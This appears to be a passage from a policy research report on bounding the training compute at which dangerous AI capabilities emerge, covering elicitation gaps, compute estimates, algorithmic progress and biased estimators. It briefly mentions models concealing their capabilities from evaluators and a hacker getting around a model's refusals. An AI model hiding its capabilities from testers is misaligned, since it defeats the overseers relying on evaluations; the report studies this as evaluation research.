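Reading through failed runs takes little effort and can change the result. METR found that a popular open-source agent did very poorly until METR added code to handle long outputs and commands that never finished. In a table of scores, those failures would have looked like a lack of ability. In the same study, two popular open-source agents did worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so a more elaborate scaffold doesn't necessarily elicit more capability.

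Readers can easily check whether an agent had enough tokens if the testers publish a curve of performance against token budget. METR gave its agents 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what it thought an efficient solution would need, and performance had levelled off by then. A flat curve is good evidence that the same agent would not benefit from more tokens. A better agent still might, since it might use its tokens differently.

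Redwood Research warns that fine-tuning a model to copy human demonstrations can hold it back, because its best strategies may differ from human ones. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. Evaluators who report using fine-tuning should therefore state whether it improved the score.

Data leakage affects negative findings differently from positive ones. If the testers tuned the model on the test questions and it still failed, the failure is more convincing. But leakage inflates the apparent gain from elicitation, so an analyst who estimated g from that gain would get too high a figure.

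Good answers to the questions about version, tools and failures should be necessary conditions, not points in a total score. A model that refuses every request will fail even with a good scaffold, and one without a debugger may fail however many prompts the testers try. If the answer to any of these three questions is bad, the result is undecided for every actor who could avoid the problem. The remaining questions determine how large a gap to allow for and which actors the finding covers.

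Many reports don't give enough detail to judge the elicitation. The 2025 comparison of model reports found all of them weak on this, though a developer may have done careful work that it didn't publish. The analyst can ask the developer, but until it answers, the fair treatment is to keep its verdict, mark the elicitation as undocumented, and calculate the lower end of the threshold estimate with and without the negative finding.

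In the running example, suppose the testers gave models A and B the right tools and removed their safety training, but tested C only through its public chat interface. C's failure is then weak evidence of what a hacker could do with it after getting around the refusals and connecting it to a computer. Model C becomes undecided for that hacker, and the lower end of the interval falls from 10²⁵ to 3×10²⁴ FLOP, before any allowance for the elicitation gap that remained in the tests of B.

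## Converting results into bounds on training compute

Allowing for the elicitation gap is one of three steps that turn a test result into a bound on C*. The analyst first finds c, the training compute of the tested model. The second step moves the result to a common date, because the compute a capability requires falls over time. The third step applies only to negative findings and divides by g. If the developer trained the model t years ago and the required compute falls by a factor of a each year, the bounds on today's threshold are:

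- capability absent: C* > c / (g × aᵗ)
- capability present: C* ≤ c / aᵗ

All these inputs except t are estimates, including c, although it sounds like a plain fact about the model.

### Estimating a model's training compute

When a developer doesn't report c, the usual source is Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public database of AI models. According to its methods page, *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers to estimate c by counting operations. Running a language model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 10¹¹ parameters trained once on 10¹³ tokens therefore took about 6×10²⁴ FLOP.

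If the developer keeps those details secret, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips achieve). Training the image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 1.25×10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1×10²¹ FLOP.

Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%, but a developer's own records can give a different figure. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of its own models, calculates training compute for the EU AI Act. The developer measured utilisation while training its smaller model, found 85% in one long stage, and used the measurements to estimate the compute for the larger one. The estimate was 4.6×10²³ FLOP, about 2.2 times what assuming 30% utilisation throughout would have given.

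Epoch AI's third method estimates c from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute and reads off the compute that matches the scores of the model in question. Epoch AI used this method for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These estimates are unsuitable for bounding C* because they are accurate only if the developer needed a typical amount of compute. If a developer reached a dangerous capability with a tenth of the usual compute, the method would still give the usual amount, and the upper bound would be ten times too high. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute.

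Each entry in the database has a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within about 31. The label describes whichever of the model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain, so the compute estimate may be more certain than its label indicates. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP and labels the entry Speculative, so the interval runs from about 2×10²⁴ to 2×10²⁷ FLOP. That covers most of the range between the lowest and highest caps in the proposals for international agreements, 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

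For a negative finding, the cautious choice is the low end of the interval for c, because overestimating c would make the lower bound on C* too high. For a positive finding, the cautious choice is the high end.

### Which computation counts

One model can have several values of c, depending on what the analyst includes. In a post written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI says it adds pre-training and post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) compute with equal weight and leaves out the compute other models use to generate synthetic training text. The database has a separate column for fine-tuning, so the analyst should check whether a given figure includes it.

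Leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data can matter. For Microsoft's phi-4, it was about 25% of the pre-training compute. The EU's AI Act counts this compute, but the Biden executive order did not.

Distillation causes a bigger discrepancy. A small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and the usual rules count only the student's training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. C* therefore depends on the counting rule as well as the date and elicitation effort, and the analyst should use the cap's rule. If the cap counts only the final run, C* is the student's training compute alone.

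Even a complete count of training compute gives every FLOP equal weight. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while GPT-4o, which was probably its base model, scored 48%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The two models have almost the same c, so a negative finding on GPT-4o would have been weak evidence that o1 lacked the capability.

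### Positive findings without a compute figure

The clearest positive findings concern closed models from 2026, above all GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models. Outsiders know very little about the training compute of such models. Epoch AI's table of models, which runs to May 2026, has no compute figure for GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited 62 selected models up to 12 August 2026. All 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had none, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. Only seven of the 62 had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, so few models can be used to relate compute to capability. The sample is not a census, and its data end before OpenAI released Astra in September, but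 the audit gives little reason to expect a compute estimate for Astra.

Without such a figure, OpenAI's determination that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity shows that C* has an upper bound, but not what it is. An analyst can still set an upper bound on C* by finding a value that c can't exceed. Suppose reliable reports put a developer's cluster at 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25×10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the whole training process at no more than 100 days. Even at 100% utilisation, c can't exceed about 1.9×10²⁷ FLOP. This bound is loose, but it doesn't depend on guessing the utilisation or the model's design.

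Negative findings have the same problem. Epoch AI has no training compute estimate for Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4, but it estimates 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with confidence labelled "Likely". If Opus 4, the largest model in its series, took at least as much compute as 3.7 Sonnet, the cautious value for its c is the low end of the interval around the 3.7 Sonnet estimate, 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. A regulator could avoid this guesswork by requiring developers to disclose training compute.

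### Moving a result to a common date

The yearly factor a is the algorithmic efficiency gain, and t is the number of years since the developer trained the model. If testers examine a two-year-old model today with better tools, g gets smaller but t is still two, because the training methods are two years old.

Researchers have measured a in different ways. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others (2024) found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year between 2012 and 2023. A later paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and modelled the score as

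capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model's score gains from more compute with the same recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of a = e^(Δb/k). With k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, a is about 6.

The weak point is k, which rests on only three families of Meta's Llama models, of four models each. Llama 2 alone gives an a of about 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50 and couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 differed.

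The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley non-profit where Barnett works. Its post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the minimum compute needed for a capability falls after some model first reaches it. The post identifies the most compute-efficient model at each of a series of capability levels and tracks how the minimum compute for each level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

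| Estimate | What it measures | a | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pre-training compute for a given performance, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64, with later data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability score, for the most capable models, without distilled ones | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| The same paper | The same, for the models with the best recipes | 9 | 3 to 40 |
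| MIRI, 2025 | Least compute of any model at a given score, distilled models included | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |

Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates. It gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

MIRI's definition is the closest to C*, since both take a minimum over models, but its figure is the least stable. In the main analysis, the yearly factor ranged from 2 at one capability level to about 30,000 at another, and a commenter argued that this spread shows the method is unreliable. When MIRI excluded two models that the commenter suspected were driving the result, the weighted average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The two disagreed less about the future. MIRI predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would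 fall by a factor of 20 in a year, and the commenter, taking MIRI's data at face value, predicted a factor of about 13.

The choice between these rates depends partly on whether any model already has the capability. Smaller models catch up quickly partly because developers can train them on the outputs of a stronger one. If no model has the capability, developers cannot do this, and something closer to the slower rate for the most capable models seems appropriate. After the first positive finding, the faster rate becomes more plausible, and C* can fall faster, at least for developers who can get access to the stronger model.

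Two other complications affect old results. Early reasoning models, such as o1, were roughly ten times as compute-efficient as their predecessors on some benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The factor of 3 covers only pre-training, so it is too small for a model that predates reasoning training. Efficiency gains may also depend on scale. In one experiment that Epoch AI discusses, a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3×10¹⁶. Nobody has measured how *a* changes around 10²⁵ FLOP, and Ho and colleagues assume it doesn't change with scale.

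Developers also differ in compute efficiency at the same date. xAI's Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5. Transformer reports that Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any other model but was not judged markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5.0×10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-5 used 6.6×10²⁵, a ratio of about 7.6, and labels both estimates Speculative. A negative finding on Grok 4 would thus support a bound well below its actual training compute. At a = 6, an inefficiency of that size has the same effect as making the result about 14 months older.

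The date adjustment lowers both kinds of bound by the same factor. This weakens old negative findings, because a reduced lower bound rules out fewer possible thresholds, and strengthens old positive findings, because a reduced upper bound rules out more. If 10²⁶ FLOP was enough for a capability last year, somewhat less is probably enough now.

Without the adjustment, an old lower bound may be false, while an old upper bound is only loose. The cautious choice is therefore a high value of a for negative results and a low value for positive results.

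### Why only negative findings are divided by g

Suppose that C* is 4×10²⁴ FLOP for a skilled hacker and that the testers' elicitation is worse by a compute-equivalent gain of 5. A model then performs as well for the testers as one trained with a fifth of the compute does for the hacker, so the testers will find the capability only in models trained with at least 5 × 4×10²⁴ = 2×10²⁵ FLOP. They find nothing in model C, which was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, although the hacker could elicit the capability from it.

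In general, a capability that would appear at C* under full elicitation appears at g × C* under weak elicitation. If a model trained with compute c fails under weak elicitation, then c < g × C*, so C* > c/g. In the example, this correction lowers the bound from 10²⁵, which is false, to 2×10²⁴, which is true.

A positive finding needs no such correction. If the testers elicited the capability, a user who is at least as skilled can too. An exact value of g would tighten the upper bound to c/g, but nobody has one. A high guess, which is cautious for a lower bound, would make the upper bound too low.

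The analyst should also avoid counting the same improvement in both *a* and *g*. MIRI scores reasoning models at their highest effort without counting the extra run-time computation, so its value of *a* already includes some gains from running models for longer. If *g* also includes those gains, the lower bound will be too low.

### The running example, corrected

So far, all six invented models have had the same date and perfect elicitation. Suppose instead that A to C were trained a year ago and tested immediately, while E and F are new. Suppose also that C was tested well enough to stay ruled out, with g = 5. With a = 3, the training compute for each negative finding is divided by 3 × 5 = 15.

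| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Outcome | Correction | Bound on today's C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁴ | ruled out | ÷ (5 × 3) | above 6.7×10²² |
| B | 3×10²⁴ | ruled out | ÷ (5 × 3) | above 2×10²³ |
| C | 10²⁵ | ruled out | ÷ (5 × 3) | above 6.7×10²³ |
| D | 3×10²⁵ | undecided | – | none |
| E | 10²⁶ | ruled in | none | at most 10²⁶ |
| F | 3×10²⁶ | ruled in | none | at most 3×10²⁶ |

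The interval has widened from 10²⁵–10²⁶, a factor of 10, to 6.7×10²³–10²⁶, a factor of 150. A regulator who sets the cap at the lower end would have to reduce it fifteenfold, to a little below the 10²⁴ in the draft treaty. If C became undecided, B would set the lower end at 2×10²³, and the interval would span a factor of 500.

The date adjustment widens the interval only because the negative findings are older than the positive ones. If E were also a year old, its bound would fall to 3.3×10²⁵ and the interval would span a factor of 50, with all of the increase coming from g. The regulator's cap would be just as low, because the whole interval would have moved down.

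If no further results arrive, the lower end keeps falling and reaches about 2.2×10²³ after another year. Bommasani and colleagues warn that compute thresholds may need very frequent updating for this reason.

For Claude Opus 4 in November 2026, eighteen months after its release, a c of 3.3×10²⁴ with the same a and g gives a lower bound of about 1.3×10²³ FLOP for the ASL-4 threshold. That bound may still be too high, because the threshold concerns state programmes, and a state could well have a larger advantage over the testers than g = 5.

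### Which input matters most

The table varies one input at a time for model C and leaves the others at c = 10²⁵, g = 5, a = 3 and t = 1. The ranges for c are Epoch AI's 90% intervals, while those for a and g are only the spread of plausible values, so the comparison is rough.

| Input | Range | Lower bound on C* (FLOP) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, Confident | within a factor of 3 | 2.2×10²³ to 2×10²⁴ | 9 |
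| c, Likely | within a factor of 10 | 6.7×10²² to 6.7×10²⁴ | 100 |
| c, Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 2.2×10²² to 2.1×10²⁵ | about 1,000 |
| g | 2 to 20 | 1.7×10²³ to 1.7×10²⁴ | 10 |
| a, after one year | 3 to 60 | 3.3×10²² to 6.7×10²³ | 20 |
| a, after two years | 3 to 60 | 5.6×10²⁰ to 2.2×10²³ | 400 |

For a closed model with a Speculative estimate, c matters most, and refining the other inputs helps little until someone discloses the compute. For an open-weight model with a Confident estimate, the largest uncertainty is in a, and its effect grows quickly with age because the formula raises a to the power t. The uncertainty about g doesn't grow with age in this way, although a user's methods may also improve after the test.

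The lowest figure in the table, 5.6×10²⁰ FLOP, is less than a twentieth of the compute used to train Toolformer in 2023. It would be surprising if so little compute were enough to train a dangerous model, so the figure is better read as a sign that a rate of 60 doesn't hold for two years at every scale than as a usable bound.

Tests of newly trained models avoid most of this uncertainty, even if the models aren't the largest. Suppose a developer uses current methods to train a model with 2×10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of model C's compute, and testers elicit it well enough for g to be 2. If they rule the capability out, the lower end of the interval rises from 6.7×10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP. This new bound doesn't depend on a until the result begins to go out of date.

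## How simple readings of the results bias the threshold

After correcting each result for date and elicitation, an analyst still has to turn the set of bounds into an estimate of C*. The obvious shortcuts are biased, mostly upwards. Overestimating C* is worse than underestimating it, because a cap set too high permits dangerous models, while one set too low stops some harmless ones.

The table applies six shortcuts at face value to models A to F. For each shortcut, the last column gives the sign that a published estimate probably used it.

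| Shortcut | Result for A to F (FLOP) | Usual error in C* | Sign in a published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the smallest ruled-in model as the threshold | 10²⁶ | too high | The threshold equals one model's training compute |
| Treat "ruled out" as absent | above 10²⁵ | too high | The lower end equals one model's training compute, with no allowance for missed capabilities |
| Take the midpoint | 3.2×10²⁵ or 5.5×10²⁵ | too high if tests miss capable models | One figure halfway between two models, with no range |
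| Count precautionary safeguards as ruled in | at most 3×10²⁵, if D has them | too low | The evidence for a positive is a safeguard level or "cannot rule out" |
| Drop undecided models | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | either way | The dataset has fewer models than the developers reported on |
| Ignore how testers chose models and tests | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | usually too high | The smallest positive model is also the smallest one that got a full evaluation |

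### The first positive model

The smallest ruled-in model is too high an estimate even when the tests are perfect, because C* lies somewhere between that model and the next one down. If the tests sometimes miss the capability, the estimate is higher still. We can calculate by how much if we assume that:

- the models are evenly spaced in log compute, so each step multiplies compute by the same factor;
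- C* is the same for every model and equally likely to fall anywhere between two neighbours;
- testers detect the capability in each capable model with the same probability p, independently of the other models;
- there are no false positives, and developers keep training larger models until testers find the capability.

The first capable model is then on average half a step above C*. Testers miss an average of (1 − p)/p capable models before they detect one, and each miss adds a step. The mean overshoot is therefore

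1/2 + (1 − p)/p = 1/p − 1/2 steps

In the running example, a step is half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2. The "typical factor" below converts the mean number of steps into compute.

| Sensitivity (p) | Mean overshoot (steps) | Typical factor | Median factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 178 | 36 |

The median is lower than the typical factor because a few long runs of misses pull up the mean. An overshoot of 178 would often require a model larger than anyone has trained, so a very insensitive test is more likely to produce no positive finding.

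Assuming a constant p is probably too pessimistic, because a model far above the threshold should be easier to catch than one just above it. If p were 0.2 for the first capable model, then 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for the next three, the mean overshoot would be about 1.8 steps, or a factor of 8.

Treating misses as independent is too optimistic, because testers use the same set of tests on every model. Suppose that set is equally likely to be good, with p = 0.8, or poor, with p = 0.2. The average p is 0.5, but one miss makes the next more likely because it suggests that the tests are poor. The chance of missing the second capable model after missing the first is 68%, not 50%. The mean overshoot is 2.6 steps, a factor of about 20 instead of 5.6.

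Evaluations of different models are likely to miss capabilities for the same reasons. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. If those conditions stay the same from one model to the next, so does the handicap. Models that conceal their capabilities could have the same effect. Mahran predicts that if elicitation leaves a model's concealment in place, giving the model a larger budget should not make detection more likely, but giving the evaluator a larger budget can.

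Testers therefore correct a shared miss by changing their methods, not by testing a slightly larger model. When a new method finds the capability for the first time, testers should also run it on the smaller models they had already cleared. If it finds the capability in model C, the upper end of the interval falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP without anyone training a new model.

### The highest danger detected

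Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model the same delay on a scale of danger instead of training compute. They order the tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, y. The true danger level of the newest model at time t is y_t. Their estimator, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects. They assume that tests for levels above y_t never detect anything, so ŷ can never exceed y_t.

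The test-sensitivity function, r(y), is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level y. It is high where testers have many good tests and zero where they have none. For ŷ to be no higher than some level x, every test between x and y_t must have failed to detect anything. The probability of this is

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y_t

The integral adds up the sensitivity over the range where the tests could have succeeded, so the larger it is, the less likely it is that they all failed. If r has the same value k everywhere, the average gap between the true level and the estimate soon settles at 1/k. Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but the estimate understates the danger. Underestimating what models of a given size can do leads to overestimating C*.

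Their illustrations use a danger scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Danger rises by one unit per time step. The lags are averages over the cases in which the tests eventually detect the crossing.

| Where the tests are strong | Better tests: average lag | Better tests: chance of missing the crossing | Weaker tests: average lag | Weaker tests: chance of missing the crossing |
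|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every level | 0.5 | close to 0 | 1.5 | just under 10% |
| Only below level 6 | just under 0.5 | about 10% | 1.27 | about 40% |

With the weaker tests, the average lag falls when testing above level 6 collapses, because most of the late detections become complete misses, which the average leaves out. An analyst who estimates the usual delay only from capabilities that testers found will therefore make testing look better than it is.

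If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, the chance of missing the crossing is over 80% for both sets, however good the tests are at lower levels. Concentrating all the testing above level 6 also works poorly, because it adds about one unit to the lag and leaves the estimate far too low before the threshold.

Bova and colleagues also simulate competition between developers. Investment in new tests starts high and then falls, so the estimates are accurate at first but become heavily biased just past the threshold. A good record on weaker models is therefore poor evidence about p for stronger ones.

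Their simulations of repeated testing assume that, as long as the tests stay the same, a test that missed a danger in one model also misses it in the next, and only tests for newly reached levels provide information. Under that assumption, testing ten more models at the same level adds no information.

These numbers are all illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at real evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and concluded that r is hard to infer from them. Real tests can give false positives, and their miss rates change as models improve. They also left to future work an estimator of what models can't do, which a regulator would need for the lower end of the interval.

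### A parallel in the fossil record

Palaeontologists have a similar problem when they date extinctions. Few animals become fossils, so the last fossil of a species almost always predates its extinction. This is called the Signor–Lipps effect, after the researchers who described it in 1982. The coelacanth, for example, is a fish that scientists thought had died out in the late Cretaceous until it turned up alive in 1938. Wang and Marshall (2016), in *Estimating times of extinction in the fossil record*, call the last fossil a biased estimate of the time of extinction and review methods that typically give a confidence interval instead.

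The parallel with the fossil record is closest if we start at the largest model and move down. The smallest model shown to have the capability is then like the last fossil of a species, and smaller models may have the capability without anyone having found it. If we move up instead, we get the reverse effect, in which the oldest known trace of a species is more recent than its origin.

These two gaps can differ greatly. Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, simulated people arriving on a continent and hunting an animal to extinction, then drew 30 dates from each of the archaeological and fossil records. The median gap was 58 years for the extinction and 486 years for the arrival. The animals died out quickly, and their remains were most common shortly before extinction. There were few people at first, so they left few sites.

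A new AI capability probably resembles the arrival more than the extinction, because a model just above the threshold may succeed only occasionally. In the simulation, raising the sample to 500 dates still left a gap of 179 years. With the original sample size, raising human population growth from 1% to 3.5% a year cut the gap to 223 years. By analogy, the overshoot should be smaller with more testing, or when a capability becomes reliable soon after it appears.

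In more than half of Surovell's runs, the sampled dates suggested that the animals had died out before people arrived, although the two had coexisted for five centuries. An analyst who compares two capabilities by their first positives can get their order wrong in the same way. If the biology tests are less sensitive than the cyber tests, biological capabilities will seem to need more compute even if they don't.

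The gap also depends on how easily a species leaves fossils. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* approximates this bias by how often each species appears in the fossil record. For AI, we could similarly estimate p from how often a test succeeds on models known to have the capability. But *Stratigraphic signatures of mass extinctions* warns that assuming random sampling doesn't fully account for the patterns in the rocks, and treating a test's misses as independent is the same kind of assumption.

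### Reading "ruled out" as absent

Under the assumptions used for the overshoot, the interval between the first positive model and the one below it contains C* only if the testers detected the capability in the first model that had it, which happens with probability p. If p is 0.5, half of these intervals miss C*, and those that miss lie entirely above it.

The largest ruled-out model below the first positive, used as a lower bound on the threshold C*, is on average 1/p − 3/2 steps above C*, where p is the sensitivity of the tests. With perfect tests (p = 1), it is on average half a step below C*, as a lower bound should be. At p = 2/3 the average error is zero, and at any lower sensitivity the model is on average above the threshold. At p = 0.2 it is 3.5 steps above, a factor of 56 in compute.

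Dividing the bound by the elicitation gap, g, helps correct the error. If g is 5, the bound drops by about 1.4 steps, which more than offsets the average error at p = 0.5 but offsets less than half of it at p = 0.2.

### The midpoint

The midpoint of the interval on a log scale is right on average only if the tests are perfect and the models are evenly spaced. Otherwise it is 1/p − 1 steps too high, which is a factor of 3.2 at p = 0.5 and 100 at p = 0.2.

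The estimate also depends on whether the midpoint is taken on a log or a linear scale. For the interval from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the log midpoint is 3.2×10²⁵ and the ordinary average is 5.5×10²⁵. For the corrected interval, 6.7×10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP, they are 8.2×10²⁴ and 5×10²⁵, a sixfold difference. The ordinary average is always at least half the upper end, so lowering the lower end barely changes it.

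Medical researchers have tested the midpoint estimate on real data. Many HIV studies have put the date of infection halfway between the last negative test and the first positive one. *Towards Estimation of HIV-1 Date of Infection* examined 350 Swedish patients from routine public testing and found that seroconversion, when antibodies appear, tended to be closer to the positive test. This could be because people seek a test when they have symptoms or know they have been at risk.

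Something similar could happen with AI if developers test most thoroughly when they suspect a capability. C* would then be nearer the upper end of the interval, but missed capabilities would have the opposite effect, putting it nearer the lower end or below it. Without knowing which effect is stronger, we can't correct the midpoint by shifting it a fixed amount.

This matters more when the interval is wider. *HIV incidence declines in a rural South African population* reports that midpoints can severely bias yearly infection rates once the gap between tests reaches a year or more. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* points out that treating the midpoint as an observed date can also make the standard error too small. However, it found midpoints harmless for estimating how many patients had relapsed by the end of a trial, provided that examination times were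 unrelated to risk.

Errors can also spread to estimates of other quantities. In one simulation from *Semiparametric accelerated failure time models with time-varying covariates under partly interval censoring*, the bias in a regression coefficient was −0.48 when it was estimated from interval midpoints and −0.004 when the method used the whole interval.

### Precautionary and undecided results

Counting precautionary safeguards as positive findings usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to every model within a factor of ten of C*. If its models are half an order of magnitude apart in compute, the smallest model with safeguards has on average 5.6 times less compute than C*. There is no error if that model turns out to have the capability, as OpenAI concluded for GPT-6 Astra.

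An analyst who makes this mistake and also uses insensitive tests may get a plausible figure, because the mistake lowers the estimate and insensitive tests raise it. But there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Dropping undecided models doesn't change the simple interval, because an undecided model sets no bound, but it discards useful information. Determining whether model D has the capability would either raise the lower end of the interval or reduce the upper end by a factor of about three. A reduction in the upper end is more likely, because a developer that can't rule out a capability has usually seen some evidence for it.

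The damage is greater when an analyst calculates how common the capability is among models of a given size. Suppose that of ten similar models, four are ruled out, one is ruled in and five are undecided. Leaving out the undecided models gives a share of 20%, but the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Undecided results aren't rare. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all in 2025, as developers that could not rule out harmful biological, cyber or chemical capabilities.

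### Which models and dangers get tested

The overshoot formula assumes that testers test every model. If they test only half of the capable ones, chosen at random, and detect the capability in 80% of those, the effective p is 0.4 and the typical overshoot is a factor of 10. In practice, developers concentrate their dangerous-capability evaluations on their most capable models, which are usually the largest. If nobody fully tests a model below 10²⁶ FLOP, the first positive can't be below 10²⁶, whatever the true threshold is.

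Academic researchers, by contrast, tend to test models that trail the frontier. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of each evaluation. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That gap is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. Its size is uncertain because few papers state when they ran their tests. Among the 746 that do and have a score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

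These papers cover fields such as medicine, law and coding rather than dangerous capabilities in particular, but they show how a negative finding can be applied to the wrong model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. If a paper tested a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and an analyst applied its negative finding to the largest models at the time, trained with 10²⁶, the lower end of the interval would be ten times too high.

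Developers also decide which tests to run on a model by how dangerous they expect it to be, as with Anthropic's partial testing of Claude Opus 4.1. The choice of which dangers to test for is largely internal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for outside validation of its risk models, because only an internal group approves them. A danger that nobody inside the company has thought of may go untested.

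As a result, p can jump at the size where developers start to worry. Suppose C* is 10²⁵ FLOP, so models C and D both have the capability. They get quick tests with p = 0.2, and only models of 10²⁶ FLOP or more get thorough ones. The quick tests have a 64% chance of missing the capability in both C and D. If they do, the first positive appears at 10²⁶ FLOP or above, where thorough testing begins, and reading it as the threshold gives an estimate at least ten times too high. Running the thorough tests on a few randomly chosen smaller models would show how often this happens.

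## Fitting a model to interval-censored results

Each of these shortcuts either discards some results or assumes the tests were right. A statistical model can use all the results at once, and the analyst has to write down its assumptions. The simplest statistical models still assume perfect tests, but even with perfect tests, five or ten AI models are too few to locate a threshold well.

### The interval likelihood

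Let F(x) be the probability that a threshold is at or below x FLOP. If the results place a threshold above L and no higher than R, the probability of that observation is

F(R) − F(L)

*Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (2025) gives this formula for patients. Two of its special cases are common in AI data. If the only result is positive, L is zero and the term is F(R). If the only result is negative, there is no upper limit and the term is 1 − F(L).

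Suppose one developer trains two models with the same data, design and training methods, and testers rule out the capability in the model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and confirm it in the one trained with 10²⁶. The pair contributes F(10²⁶) − F(10²⁵) to the likelihood. Another developer's single negative result at 3×10²⁵ FLOP contributes 1 − F(3×10²⁵). The likelihood of the dataset is the product of all such terms, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the F that maximizes it.

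Multiplying the terms assumes that the recipes' thresholds are independent of each other. It also assumes non-informative censoring, which is doubtful for AI models.

### Estimating F without assuming its shape

Turnbull's estimator, from 1976, assumes only that F never falls as compute rises. It needs an interval for each of many recipes, and the intervals have to overlap in different ways to show where the thresholds cluster. Cho and colleagues note that it has no closed formula, so a computer has to find it by repetition:

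1. List the lower and upper ends of all the intervals. Keep only the short stretches that run from a lower end to an upper end with no other end in between.
2. Give each stretch the same probability.
3. Share out each recipe's threshold among the stretches inside its interval, in proportion to their current probabilities.
4. Average the shares over all recipes to get new probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

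Step 1 does not reduce the maximum likelihood because, according to *From Risk Sets to Martingales* (2022), probability placed anywhere else can move to a neighbouring stretch without lowering the likelihood.

*Maximum Approximate Bernstein Likelihood Estimation in Proportional Hazard Model for Interval-Censored Data* (2019) discusses a small example by Gentleman and Geyer. We can read it as six recipes whose thresholds lie in three adjacent bands of compute, with boundaries at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The intervals are 0–1, 0–2, 0–2, 1–3, 1–3 and 2–3. The lowest band gets all of the first recipe and half of each 0–2 recipe, for a total of two recipes out of six, or a third. By the same reasoning, the other two bands get a third each.

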